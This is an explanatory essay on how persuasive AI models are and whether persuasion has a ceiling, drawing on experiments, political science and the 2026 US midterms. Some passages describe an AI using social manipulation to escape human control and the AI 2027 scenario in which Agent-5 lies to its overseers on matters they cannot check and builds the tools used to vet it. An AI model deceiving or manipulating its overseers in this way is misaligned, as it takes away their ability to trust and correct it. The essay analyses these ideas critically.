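Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities in its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. This is narrower than OpenAI's old category, since a model could be very persuasive about the pension age, for example, without meeting the threshold. But it commits the company to looking for the capability, which a usage policy doesn't.

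A capability threshold also doesn't measure what a model will agree to do. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports how often newer models agreed to argue for things like mass murder and human trafficking. GPT 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried less than 10% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost every request, up from 35% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers counted every attempt, regardless of how convincing it was.

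## Is there a ceiling on persuasion?

The slopes for model size suggest slow gains, but they come from models whose developers mostly weren't trying to make them persuasive. People who expect AI to become far more persuasive argue that nobody has yet searched hard for the most persuasive things to say, and that an AI could do so.

### Why an AI might find better methods

*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the sixth chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), lists social manipulation among the "superpowers" that would help an AI take over the world, since the AI could use it to escape human control. An AI that started without this skill but was very good at AI research could build its own social skills, so a developer might end up with a persuasive model without ever training it to persuade.

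Five years before he and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2020) explained in *Persuasion Tools* why persuasion might have a lot of room for improvement. He compares some persuasion strategies to complicated engines, which work well only after tuning. Human persuaders lack the data and time to tune them. A canvasser may hold 10,000 conversations in her career, but she spreads them over many causes and rarely learns what anyone thought a week later. Software with records of millions of conversations could check how similar people had responded. In Kokotajlo's invented example, the software detects that challenging certain people about machine consciousness, then kindly changing the subject, makes half of them accept an argument for machine rights a week later, compared with 10% otherwise.

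He expected persuasion tools to improve gradually, and defences to improve too. He didn't expect the tools to drive the world insane, but he thought even a small shift would make it harder for a society to notice and solve its problems.

Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) considers spending $100 million to pay people to chat with an AI. At $20 an hour, that would buy 5 million hours, or 30 million ten-minute conversations, each followed by a question about what the person now believes. That is several hundred times the number of participants in the *Science* study of 19 models.

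Barnes also thinks human persuasion is limited by how much time one person can spend on another. A canvasser gets a few minutes with each voter, while a spouse gets years and probably has far more influence. An AI could give everyone that much attention. It wouldn't have to convince anybody permanently, as long as people trusted it above other sources and came back before the effect wore off. This is a good reply to the finding that most of the effect of one conversation fades.

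### How much can selection achieve?

Suppose the effects of a campaign's messages follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, so about two thirds of them lie within s of the average. If the campaign could measure each message perfectly and keep only the best, that message's expected effect would be about 1.5s above average with 10 messages to choose from, 3.2s with 1,000 and 4.9s with a million. Going from 1,000 messages to a million adds only about 1.6s, because extreme values on a bell curve become rare very quickly.

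The same calculation works for persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human in their first two experiments. In those experiments, the AI averaged 13.9 points and the elite debaters averaged 8.3 before coaching. The debaters differed from one another no more than chance would produce, so the researchers used a fallback figure of 0.7 points for s, pooled from all the human groups. With that figure, we would expect the best of a million debaters to reach 8.3 + 4.9 × 0.7, or about 11.7 points, still well below the AI. Only about one debater in 1.6 quadrillion would match the AI.

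That last number is a reason to be suspicious of the method. The spread of 0.7 is very uncertain, and the winners of the online tournament seem to have varied more. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate a 0.09% chance that another such winner would beat the AI. Since the winners averaged 7.2 points, this implies a spread of about 2.1.

| Best of | Elite debaters (average 8.3, spread 0.7) | Tournament winners (average 7.2, spread 2.1) |
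|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.4 | 10.4 |
| 1,000 | 10.6 | 14.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 11.7 | 17.4 |

The best of a thousand tournament winners might equal the AI, and the best of a million might beat it comfortably. In the experiments, though, none of the 318 individual estimates exceeded the AI's average. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater.

The tournament gives a rough check on how much ordinary people vary in persuasiveness. About the top tenth of its 1,154 entrants went on to the main experiment, where they were 2.5 points more persuasive than random members of the public. The top tenth of a bell curve averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the middle, so even if the tournament selected perfectly, the standard deviation would have to be 1.4 points to produce that gap. But the winners were also paid more and had three hours of practice, which may account for some of the gap.

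The calculation also assumes that the bell curve holds far out in its tail, where nobody has any data. If a few messages are exceptionally persuasive, the best of a million could be much better than the table suggests. These spreads measure differences between people, with each person's results averaged over several conversations. Single messages probably vary more, because averaging partly cancels out a debater's best and worst arguments.

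### Moving the whole distribution

The AI in these experiments could send nearly 300 words in under a second, which seems to have raised the average effect of its conversations. Without that speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, so it wasn't a one-in-a-quadrillion debater.

An optimiser could also raise the average by working in rounds. It would test 1,000 messages, keep the best, write 1,000 variations on it and test again. If the variations vary as much around the winner as the original messages did around their average (s = 0.7), each round adds about 2.3 points. Ten rounds would use 10,000 messages and add about 23 points, compared with 2.7 from testing 10,000 messages in a single round.

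If the spread instead halves each round, because the easy improvements are made first, the gains would be 2.3 points, 1.1, 0.6 and so on, and would never total more than about 4.5 points. People who disagree about whether there is a ceiling mostly disagree about which of these cases is closer to the truth.

The little evidence there is favours the second case. In the *Science* study, having a second model pick the best reply made commercial models only slightly more persuasive, probably because their replies were so alike. In a small experiment in optimising people, the coached debaters made 54% more factual claims per conversation after about eight hours with the coaching tool, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could have been chance. Both tests were far smaller in scale than what Barnes had in mind.

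### Reasons to expect a limit

Adding more facts has diminishing returns. In the 2026 study, an increase from about 12 claims per conversation to 37 came with a gain of 4.2 points. If the logarithmic pattern continued, another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims. The AI was already writing around 1,800 words in a typical conversation. Three times as many would take over 20 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI therefore can't keep becoming more persuasive by adding facts, though it could still choose better ones.

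The feedback is also noisy. Two people can hear the same message and move in opposite directions for unrelated reasons, such as one of them being tired. Suppose this makes individual results vary by 20 points. Measuring one message's average effect to within about a point then takes 400 conversations, and a point is more than the spread of 0.7 among messages. On these assumptions, the best use of Barnes's 30 million conversations would be to test roughly 5,000 messages 6,000 times each, which would gain about 2.4 points for $100 million. With a spread of 2.1, the gain would be about 8 points for the same money. A reward model could do better by learning from all the conversations at once, instead of treating each message as a separate experiment.

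More conversations wouldn't remove every problem. Barnes points out that a rating given straight after a chat measures a short-term effect, and that people don't always believe what they say they believe. An AI trained on such ratings might become excellent at changing the ratings without having much lasting effect on people's beliefs. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, and companies could follow users for months, but it is hard to tell which of a thousand messages changed someone's mind.

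Adapting to one person is harder still, because the optimiser can't start again after a failed attempt. Kokotajlo notes that someone who stole a copy of an AI could try huge numbers of inputs on it until one made it obey. Nobody can do this to a senator, because if the first approach annoys her, the second has to persuade her despite that annoyance.

People also have interests and knowledge that no message can remove. A man three years from retirement will lose money if the state pension age rises, however well an AI explains the public finances. In the UK experiments, 48% of those who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% in the human groups, but about half still did not. The AI's lead over humans was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

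Barnes adds an evolutionary argument that we shouldn't expect many simple tricks to work on people, because our ancestors gained by manipulating others and lost by being easy to manipulate. Sceptics make a related argument about epistemic vigilance, the checks by which people judge whether to believe a source. Barnes applies the evolutionary argument to short conversations with people we have no reason to trust, so it gives less reason to expect people to resist an assistant that has been right about everything for a year.

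Rivals with the same tools would limit what a persuader achieves, even if they didn't limit its skill. A voter who hears equally excellent cases for and against a tram line may keep her original view. But Kokotajlo expected the tools to be unevenly distributed. Hackenburg and colleagues add that equal access wouldn't guarantee a fair contest, because the companies that make the models could decide which positions the models will argue for.

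All this makes some limit likely, but nobody knows how high it is. Barnes imagined telling people that they were about to meet a charismatic AI that might lie to them and show them fake videos. She would call its persuasion highly competent if about half of them came away trusting it more than any other source for the next few days. She guessed there was a 15% chance that $100 million of effort could achieve this at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. She called her numbers "very made-up", and they are mainly useful for showing that someone can take the optimisation argument seriously and still think such an effort would probably fail, at least on that timetable.

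### Acting against your own interests

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the clearest prediction of a ceiling in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that machines far outperform people at chess because it rewards fast calculation, which people are bad at. In many other areas, they think people are already close to the limit because most of the remaining error is "irreducible", meaning that it comes from chance and skill cannot remove it. Their two examples are forecasting and persuasion. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

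Narayanan and Kapoor's words about self-interest exclude most of the existing evidence, as they intended. They criticise Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim and others could donate a £20 bonus to charity. Saying you believe a claim requires no sacrifice, and people often give to charity without any persuasion from an AI.

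Later experiments come closer to a proper test:

| Experiment | What a persuaded listener lost | Human persuaders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK policy conversations | Nothing | Elite debaters and professional canvassers | AI ahead by 4.6 to 5.9 points |
| Save the Children donations | Part or all of a £1 bonus | Professional canvassers | AI raised 14.7 pence more per person |
| Quiz with cash for correct answers, when persuaders argued for wrong ones | Payment for a correct answer | Paid amateurs | AI cut accuracy by 15.1 points, humans by 7.8 |

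Nobody has tested the prediction. The quiz comes closest on self-interest, because people who took Claude's bad advice lost money, but its human persuaders were untrained and wrote very little. The donation experiment used trained human persuaders, but a pound is a very small sacrifice and many of the donors were probably glad to make it. Neither experiment included a team of persuaders with prepared material, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the strongest opponent.

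The experiments weaken the argument that trained people are already near the limit of persuasion, because an AI moved policy opinions about 1.7 times as far as elite debaters did. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they aren't sure how much to allow for minor human limitations, such as limited patience, and they could count slow typing as another. The AI's tie with the debaters at human speed would then support their view. But an AI trying to persuade people would have no reason to type slowly.

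*AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply to the essay, claims that events are already proving both predictions wrong. On persuasion, it cites Salvi's debates with GPT-4, where listeners lost nothing by changing their minds and the human debaters were ordinary participants. It also cites two suicides linked to chatbots, one of a fourteen-year-old, and a man whom a Replika chatbot may have encouraged to try to kill Queen Elizabeth II. These cases involve terrible harm of a kind that experiments rightly avoid. They give strong reason to worry about chatbots and vulnerable people, but they can't show that an AI is better than a trained human at persuading people to harm themselves or others. It is also hard to know how much the chatbot contributed in each case.

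Forecasting may offer an earlier test of the general argument. According to the same reply, the Forecasting Research Institute expects language models to match the best human forecasters by about mid-2027. That would be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If the models then became much more accurate than the best humans, it would be harder to believe that people are near the limit in forecasting or in persuasion.

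A fair test of the persuasion half of the prediction would set an AI against a prepared team of negotiators, with listeners who would lose perhaps a week's pay by giving in. The researchers would also have to decide whether the listeners should know about the loss. Hardly anyone will knowingly act against their own interests for a stranger, so the prediction is fairly likely to hold if it covers only people who know what they are giving up. If it also covers people who don't realise, every successful fraud counts, and the quiz results suggest that AI may be good at fraud. The *AI 2027* scenario depends only on this second kind of success, since the officials who keep Agent-5 running believe that it is on their side.

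## Why do sceptics expect persuasion to have small effects?

Sceptics about AI persuasion draw on political science research that predates the chatbot experiments and found that campaigns change few minds. They also draw on a theory from psychology about why people are harder to fool than we tend to assume.

### From Erie County to field experiments

The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues repeatedly interviewed the same voters in Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 presidential campaign. Few of them changed sides, and the campaign mostly strengthened preferences they already had. In 1960 Joseph Klapper reviewed the research on mass media and similarly concluded that the media usually reinforce what their audience already thinks. This became known as the minimal-effects view.

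Randomised experiments can detect a campaign's effect even when rival campaigns cancel each other out. If each side wins over 50,000 of the other's supporters, the totals stay the same, although both campaigns were persuasive. In an experiment, a campaign's opponents don't know which voters are in the control group, so they can't aim their replies only at the treatment group.

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) analysed 40 such experiments, in which American campaigns had tried to win votes by mail, by phone, on the doorstep or through advertising. It also added nine new experiments. The table shows the average effects. Joshua Kalla later ran the eight-week test of a covertly persuasive chatbot.

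| Contest and timing | Average effect in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

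The best guess is that contact in the last two months before a general election persuades about one voter in 800, so a campaign that reached 80,000 voters would gain about 100 votes. The most optimistic estimate is one in 175. Kalla and Broockman call the effects in primaries and early in a campaign clearly positive, which slightly overstates the evidence because both confidence intervals include zero. The result for ballot measures is better supported.

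Earlier experiments on personal contact were too imprecise to show that a doorstep conversation works better than a leaflet, though it ought to. The researchers ran the nine new studies with Working America, a canvassing organisation. Voters first filled in a survey on dozens of subjects, so that they would be less likely to connect it with the later visit. Canvassers then delivered either a political message or a placebo. In the political version, they asked which issue mattered most to the voter and explained the candidates' records on it. Working America then surveyed people from both groups who had come to the door.

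With the new results included, personal contact in the last two months had an average effect of 0.58 percentage points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66. The top of that range would mean one extra vote for every 60 conversations, enough to decide a close race. "Zero" is therefore a best guess, and the data are also consistent with a small effect.

The canvassers were able to persuade voters. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, support for their candidate was about 11 points higher a week after their visits. In Ohio's 2016 Senate race, conversations in late August and early September moved voters by about 6 points. But that gain had disappeared by election day, and the same canvassing in the final weeks had no measurable effect.

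Kalla and Broockman think party labels explain much of this. By the last weeks of a general election, voters have already heard the arguments and kept the ones they care about, and they use the party label to settle most of their remaining doubts. In primaries and ballot measures, voters have no party label to guide them, so a canvasser's argument has more effect.

The few exceptions took a lot of work. In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find supporters of its cause, many of whom didn't realise that their Republican senator didn't consistently agree with them. It then mailed them his record, which moved their votes by about 4 points. Few campaigns could copy this, because most voters don't answer surveys. An AI assistant might not need a survey, though, since its users may already have mentioned their views while asking for help with something else.

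### One more advertisement

In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck reported 59 experiments on 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign. Over 29 weeks between March and election day, they showed current advertisements to representative samples of Americans, 34,000 people in all, while a control group watched a car insurance advertisement.

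The political advertisements moved opinions of a candidate by 0.049 points on a scale from 1 to 5, which is about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

A small average can hide large effects that cancel out, for instance if an attack advertisement wins over independents but annoys the other party's supporters. Coppock and colleagues looked for this and found little sign of it. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded to similar degrees. This fits the later finding that tailoring an AI's arguments to the listener makes them little more persuasive.

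The researchers also show how selective publication could lead people to believe that advertisements are powerful. If journals had published only the statistically significant results from these experiments, readers would have seen four large effects on candidates' ratings, three of them in the wrong direction, and theorists would have tried to explain what was special about those four weeks.

However, *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, by Tappin, Slezak and colleagues, found small but meaningful differences in how well advertisements persuaded people. It analysed a complete archive of 617 advertisements that 51 American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. This gives some support to people who expect an AI to improve messages by testing them, though it also suggests that the improvements would be modest.

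Most of these experiments relied on surveys. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) instead compared actual votes across precincts in a randomised test of advertisements that appeared more than 1.1 million times. The advertisements again had a small effect on the Democratic vote share.

These experiments don't measure what a whole campaign achieves. They test the effect of adding one advertisement or one visit to everything else voters see, and as The New Republic's *Do political ads even work* points out, no candidate will stop advertising just to find out whether it works. Many tiny effects could add up to a large one. Coppock and colleagues found that an extra advertisement worked about as well in battleground states as elsewhere, even though people there had already seen far more of them, so voters may not stop responding after the first few. The experiments also don't show what a candidate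 could gain by changing position on an issue or getting better press coverage.

### How far this applies to AI

The AI experiments found larger effects, but mostly on a different kind of question. When an AI argued for a presidential candidate in 2024, it moved American voters by 2 to 4 points. That is still small, though perhaps two or three times the effect of an advertisement measured on a comparable scale.

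The 13-point shift in the UK study was in views on policies such as raising the pension age. Participants weren't choosing between parties, and nobody was arguing the other side, so Kalla and Broockman would probably have expected persuasion to work there. They would also have expected much of the effect to fade, as it did in Ohio.

The older research therefore gives good reason to doubt that chatbots will change many votes for president, but much less reason to doubt that they could change opinions on subjects people have hardly thought about. For most people, whether to trust a new AI system is at first one of those subjects.

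### Epistemic vigilance

These experiments show that persuasion often fails, but they give less evidence about what goes on in the listener's mind. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) proposes that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. It argues that listeners want true and useful information, while speakers want to produce some effect in the listener, which a lie may do as well as the truth. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listening was no longer worthwhile. Since people talk to each other all the time, they must be judging whom to trust well enough to benefit from listening.

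People can be vigilant without being constantly suspicious. Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance to walking down a crowded street. We trust strangers not to bump into us, but we also watch where they are going, usually without realising it. If someone comes towards us staring at the ground, we pay more attention.

Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, developed the idea in his book *Not Born Yesterday*. According to Mercier (2017), people check a message by comparing it with what they already believe, considering whether its source is competent and well-meaning, and evaluating its arguments.

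The theory predicts that people will accept plausible, low-risk claims fairly easily and resist claims that are implausible or risky to act on. Suppose a stranger who sells roofs knocks on your door and says that yours needs replacing. You haven't noticed any leaks and don't know whether he understands roofs, so you would want a second opinion before spending £10,000. If he had only said that it was going to rain, you might have taken an umbrella without checking the forecast. This would explain why a chatbot can make someone a little warmer towards the monarchy but would struggle to persuade them to hand over their savings.

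Mercier applies the theory to propaganda, demagogues and advertising, which people often cite as proof that the public is gullible. The New York Journal of Books review *Not Born Yesterday* summarises Mercier's book as arguing that mass persuasion based on falsehoods ultimately fails. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that writers have exaggerated how gullible people are, but doubts that vigilance makes deception rare or unsuccessful. The doubt seems reasonable, because a fraudster who approaches a thousand people can live off the three who believe him, even if the average person wouldn't be fooled.

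Another difficulty is that these mechanisms evolved long before chatbots. Mercier considers whether people who are well protected against each other might still be gullible when faced with something new, such as clever marketing. An AI that can discuss anything for hours is newer still, and we can't tell from evidence about older media whether our defences work against it.

Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues that listeners' vigilance is also the main reason speakers are honest. This should work best on speakers who need people to keep believing them. The persuaders in most AI experiments talked to strangers and had little reputation to protect. Agent-5 in *AI 2027* needs officials to keep trusting it, so it gives them good advice and lies only about matters they can't check.

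### Attention and settled opinions

In 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Mercier applied this way of thinking to generative AI. Many people feared that it would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to each reader. The researchers called these fears overblown. They argued that misinformation was already plentiful and that most people saw little of it because they had little interest in it, so producing more would not make much difference. People could already make convincing fakes without AI, and there was little evidence that tailoring a falsehood to its reader made it much more effective.

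Experiments since then have shown that AI can be very persuasive, and Simon now calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks the difficult part is getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, a campaign pays $48 to $75 for each voter it persuades with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods. AI makes the conversation almost free, but the campaign saves only a quarter to a half because it still has to find people who will listen.

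Hackenburg and colleagues make the related point that online content varies much more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is to each viewer. A message that reaches ten million people may therefore persuade more of them than a more persuasive message that reaches ten thousand.

This is a good argument about campaigns, which have to get people's attention. A chatbot that people use every day already has their attention, though it would still have to change settled opinions.

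### Deep canvassing

The best-known exception to minimal effects comes from the two researchers who found an effect of about zero. In a 2016 paper in *Science*, Broockman and Kalla reported that doorstep conversations had durably reduced prejudice against transgender people. The canvassers used deep canvassing, which involves listening at length before arguing. Kalla and Broockman cite this work as a reason for cautious optimism that campaigns could find better ways to persuade.

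The two findings are compatible because someone who talks about prejudice with a canvasser isn't choosing between parties, and no rival organisation calls the next day to argue the opposite. But the canvassing result rules out the simple sceptical view that people's attitudes hardly ever change for long. It also supports Barnes's point about an AI that has time to talk to everyone.

More recent evidence suggests that listening alone isn't enough. In 71% of the human conversations in the UK study, the persuaders said they relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite an experiment in which high-quality, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

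The change didn't last in the UK study either. Among the people who answered again months later, the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. This is weak evidence against deep canvassing, because a typed chat about the pension age is very different from a doorstep conversation about prejudice. Still, it suggests that length alone doesn't make a conversation's effect last.

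### False claims that listeners missed

If people are good at judging what they hear, they should notice when someone tells them many false things. The UK study is the most direct test of this for AI persuasion. An automated system fact-checked the persuaders' claims, and participants rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up".

The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and participants' sense of having been lied to was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Inaccuracy accounted for about a quarter of 1% of the variation in suspicion. In practice, participants were no more suspicious of a persuader who got many facts wrong than of one who got nearly everything right.

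Inaccurate claims were also associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the total number of claims accounted for 89%. If participants had ignored the false claims, the number of accurate ones should have predicted persuasion at least as well as the total. Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

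The test has some weaknesses. It asked about lying, so a listener who noticed a wrong statistic but thought the persuader had misremembered it could still give a low rating for lying. Thirteen group averages are too few to draw firm conclusions from the gap between 75% and 89%, and the test did not assign false claims at random. But if participants had been able to spot inaccuracy reliably, the correlation would probably have been well above 0.05.

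Their failure to spot it isn't surprising. Someone in a 14-minute chat can't easily tell whether a figure about pension costs is right, but she can tell whether her partner answers the question, gives details and seems to know the subject. These are decent signs of competence in people, because it is hard to talk fluently and in detail about pensions without knowing something about them. A language model can produce an invented figure as easily as a real one, so the same signs are much less informative. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the sheer number of arguments may also have made the case look strong.

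Opposing beliefs didn't reduce the AI's advantage over human persuaders either. The AI's lead was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed to the position, compared with 3.7 points among those who were already fairly favourable. Part of this difference may be because opponents had more room to move.

The AI's long, fast messages may also have left people less time to think of objections, but that probably doesn't fully explain why they accepted its false claims. Psychologists have found that opinions formed without much scrutiny tend to fade sooner, so if that were the full explanation, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans'. Instead, the AI kept at least as large a share of its original effect as the humans did.

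### Nothing at stake

A sceptic can accept these results and still believe that people are vigilant. Checking takes effort, and Sperber and colleagues expect people to make almost none when the information doesn't matter to them.

Sperber and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues. Participants read statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. If something distracted them during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. Gilbert took this as evidence that people believe first and check afterwards. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other psychologists ran similar experiments with statements that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", people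 did not accept them automatically.

The participants in the UK study also had little at stake. Their conversations could not affect where the Parthenon Marbles were kept, and they lost no money if they believed a false claim about them. An official who might lose her job over a mistake has much more reason to check a claim.

The reply is fair but incomplete. Voters in the campaign experiments also had very little at stake as individuals, since a single vote almost never decides an election, yet canvassers could hardly move them. Party labels and months of earlier arguments seem to explain more of the difference than stakes do.

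People also follow bad advice when it costs them money, as they did in the quiz by Liu and colleagues, which paid for correct answers. The quiz also gives sceptics some support, because people grew warier once they realised Claude was misleading them. But that took one bad experience, and the sums were small.

Sceptics would have a stronger case if they said in advance how much must be at stake before people start checking. Otherwise they can explain any success of AI persuasion by saying that the listeners didn't care enough. A researcher could test the effect of stakes by offering people £1, £20 or £200 to resist the same false claims and giving them time to look the claims up.

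High stakes only protect people if they can see what they might lose by agreeing to a request and can check the request independently. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* has strong reasons to be careful, and it does ask for evidence about Agent-5, but much of that evidence comes from tools that Agent-5 built.

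## Has AI persuasion worked outside experiments?

In November 2026 the United States held its first national elections since AI beat elite debaters and professional canvassers in experiments. Two weeks later, Tadepalli reasoned that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use software that out-argues experts, there should be signs of it working. He found none in the election results or on social media. Much of his evidence, though, shows only that AI rarely got people to listen, and is less informative about how well it persuades those who do listen.

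### Advertisements

PolitiFact reported that the 2024 election did not bring the flood of AI misinformation that many people had expected. False claims about mail-in ballots and voting machines spread widely, mostly through ordinary posts and out-of-context videos or pictures. Paul Barrett of New York University told PolitiFact that misleading voters had not required generative AI.

By 2026 AI was much more common in political advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group, finds advertisements made or altered with AI by looking for disclaimers, following news reports and checking the advertisements it already tracks for visible signs of AI (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). The table adds later counts from International Business Times UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) and UA.News' *More than $187 million spent on AI political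 ads in the US*.

| Count published or ending | AI advertisements found | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| 11 October 2026 | 220 | $137 million |
| November 2026 | Nearly 300 | $187 million |

The group had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 cycle. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports a more than 3,000-fold increase, though some of it may come from people looking harder. The 2026 total is too low, because most of these advertisements carry no disclaimer and a good fake is hard to spot. Even so, the identified AI advertisements account for less than 3% of all advertising spending, which Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026) puts at more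 than $7 billion by late October.

Campaigns have mostly used AI to make images. One advertisement in Michigan used AI to show the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at cards that read "Death to America". A political committee chose that attack, and AI made the scene cheap to produce. Fred Davis, who makes campaign advertisements, says a scene that once cost $2 million now costs about $200,000, according to International Business Times UK. Lower production costs help campaigns, but they have little to do with whether an AI can find a persuasive argument.

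Tadepalli notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI advertising and lost badly, and that campaigns admitted the ads hadn't been very effective. He puts most weight on the polls, arguing that if AI messages had changed minds, they should have produced a late swing to the Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

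The poll argument has several weaknesses. A voter who changed her mind in September because of an advertisement would have told a pollster so in October, so the poll would have been right. Only persuasion in the last few days would cause the kind of error Tadepalli is looking for. Polls also go wrong when pollsters misjudge who will turn out, or when one party's supporters are less willing to answer. If AI advertisements worked about as well as the ordinary ones that Coppock and colleagues tested, which moved voting intentions by 0.7 points, a polling error of four points could easily hide their effect. The Republicans might also have lost by more without the AI advertisements.

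Tadepalli's evidence does count against a very large effect, because somebody would probably have noticed if AI advertisements had moved voters by ten points in the final week. But there was little reason to expect an effect that large from a 30-second film. UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026) reports a suggestion from New York University's Center for Technology Policy that such advertisements are better for raising money and mobilising supporters than for changing votes. The experiments that alarmed people mostly used conversations. *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) reports that in one of them a brief chat was roughly four times as persuasive as a television advertisement.

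### Chatbots that text voters

Campaigns have also tried AI conversations. The San Francisco Standard's *This Silicon Valley candidate is using freakishly smart AI bots* (2024) describes an automated call on behalf of Peter Dixon, a candidate for Congress. The software talked to a reporter for ten minutes about housing, abortion and Donald Trump. When the reporter claimed to have heard that Dixon wanted to take away people's coffee, it replied that coffee was safe with him. The call was good evidence that software could hold such a conversation, but it didn't show whether the conversations won votes.

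By 2026 the usual method was texting. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports on Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who used chatbots to text voters. Although he describes himself as "personally pretty against AI", he wanted people to feel that his campaign was listening. Some campaigns use these chatbots to change minds, while others mainly want a record of what voters care about.

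Companies that sell the service and groups that use it have published some numbers. Wisconsin Public Radio got the figures in the first row of the table from Defend Our Courts, a group supporting Chris Taylor for the state's Supreme Court. The other rows come from Vector Political, a texting company, through KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) and then CBS News. The last column is calculated by division.

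| Sender | Sent | Response | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Our Courts | Texts to over 1.1 million voters | Over 10,000 replies | 0.9% |
| Vector Political, by July 2026 | 2.5 million texts | 20,000–30,000 conversations | 0.8–1.2% |
| Vector Political, by October 2026 | 3 million texts | 35,000 conversations | 1.2% |

Vector Political also told KERA News that 5–10% of people respond. This figure and the rate of one conversation per hundred texts could both be right, since 5% of people would have answered if the company texted each person five times. But the company is selling the service, and the Wisconsin figure, which counts voters rather than texts, is below 1%. Tadepalli cites a campaign that got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted.

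He adds that 10–20% of those who replied stayed for an hour or more. The hour may be an overstatement, because Vector Political gave KERA News the same range for people who exchange at least ten texts, which might take only a few minutes.

### What 100,000 texts achieve

Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters and 1.7% of them, or 1,700 people, reply. If 10–20% of those people keep talking to the chatbot, it has 170 to 340 long conversations. In the experiment before the 2024 presidential election, about one in 25 Americans switched to the AI's candidate, according to David Rand in Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). At that rate, the campaign would gain 7 to 14 votes. The table shows how the number of votes would change with a more persuasive AI or a larger audience.

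| Case | Long conversations | Share who switch | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply rates as reported | 170–340 | 1 in 25 | 7–14 |
| An AI twice as persuasive | 170–340 | 2 in 25 | 14–27 |
| An AI that persuades everyone who stays | 170–340 | All | 170–340 |
| The original AI, but every voter talks to it | 100,000 | 1 in 25 | 4,000 |

If everyone talked to today's AI, it would gain more than ten times as many votes as an irresistible AI that reached only the campaign's audience. The AI's lead over elite debaters matters even less. If debaters typed the replies and were about 60% as persuasive as the AI, as in the UK study, the campaign would lose three to five votes. Software's main advantage is that it can hold thousands of conversations at once, which would take a lot of debaters.

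The first row is probably too optimistic. Rand's participants had signed up for a paid study, and he warns that voting intentions aren't votes. The effect also fades over the following weeks. But some of the people who replied and soon left may have changed their minds too. At these rates, an effort the size of Wisconsin's would gain roughly 75 to 150 votes, which could decide only a very close election.

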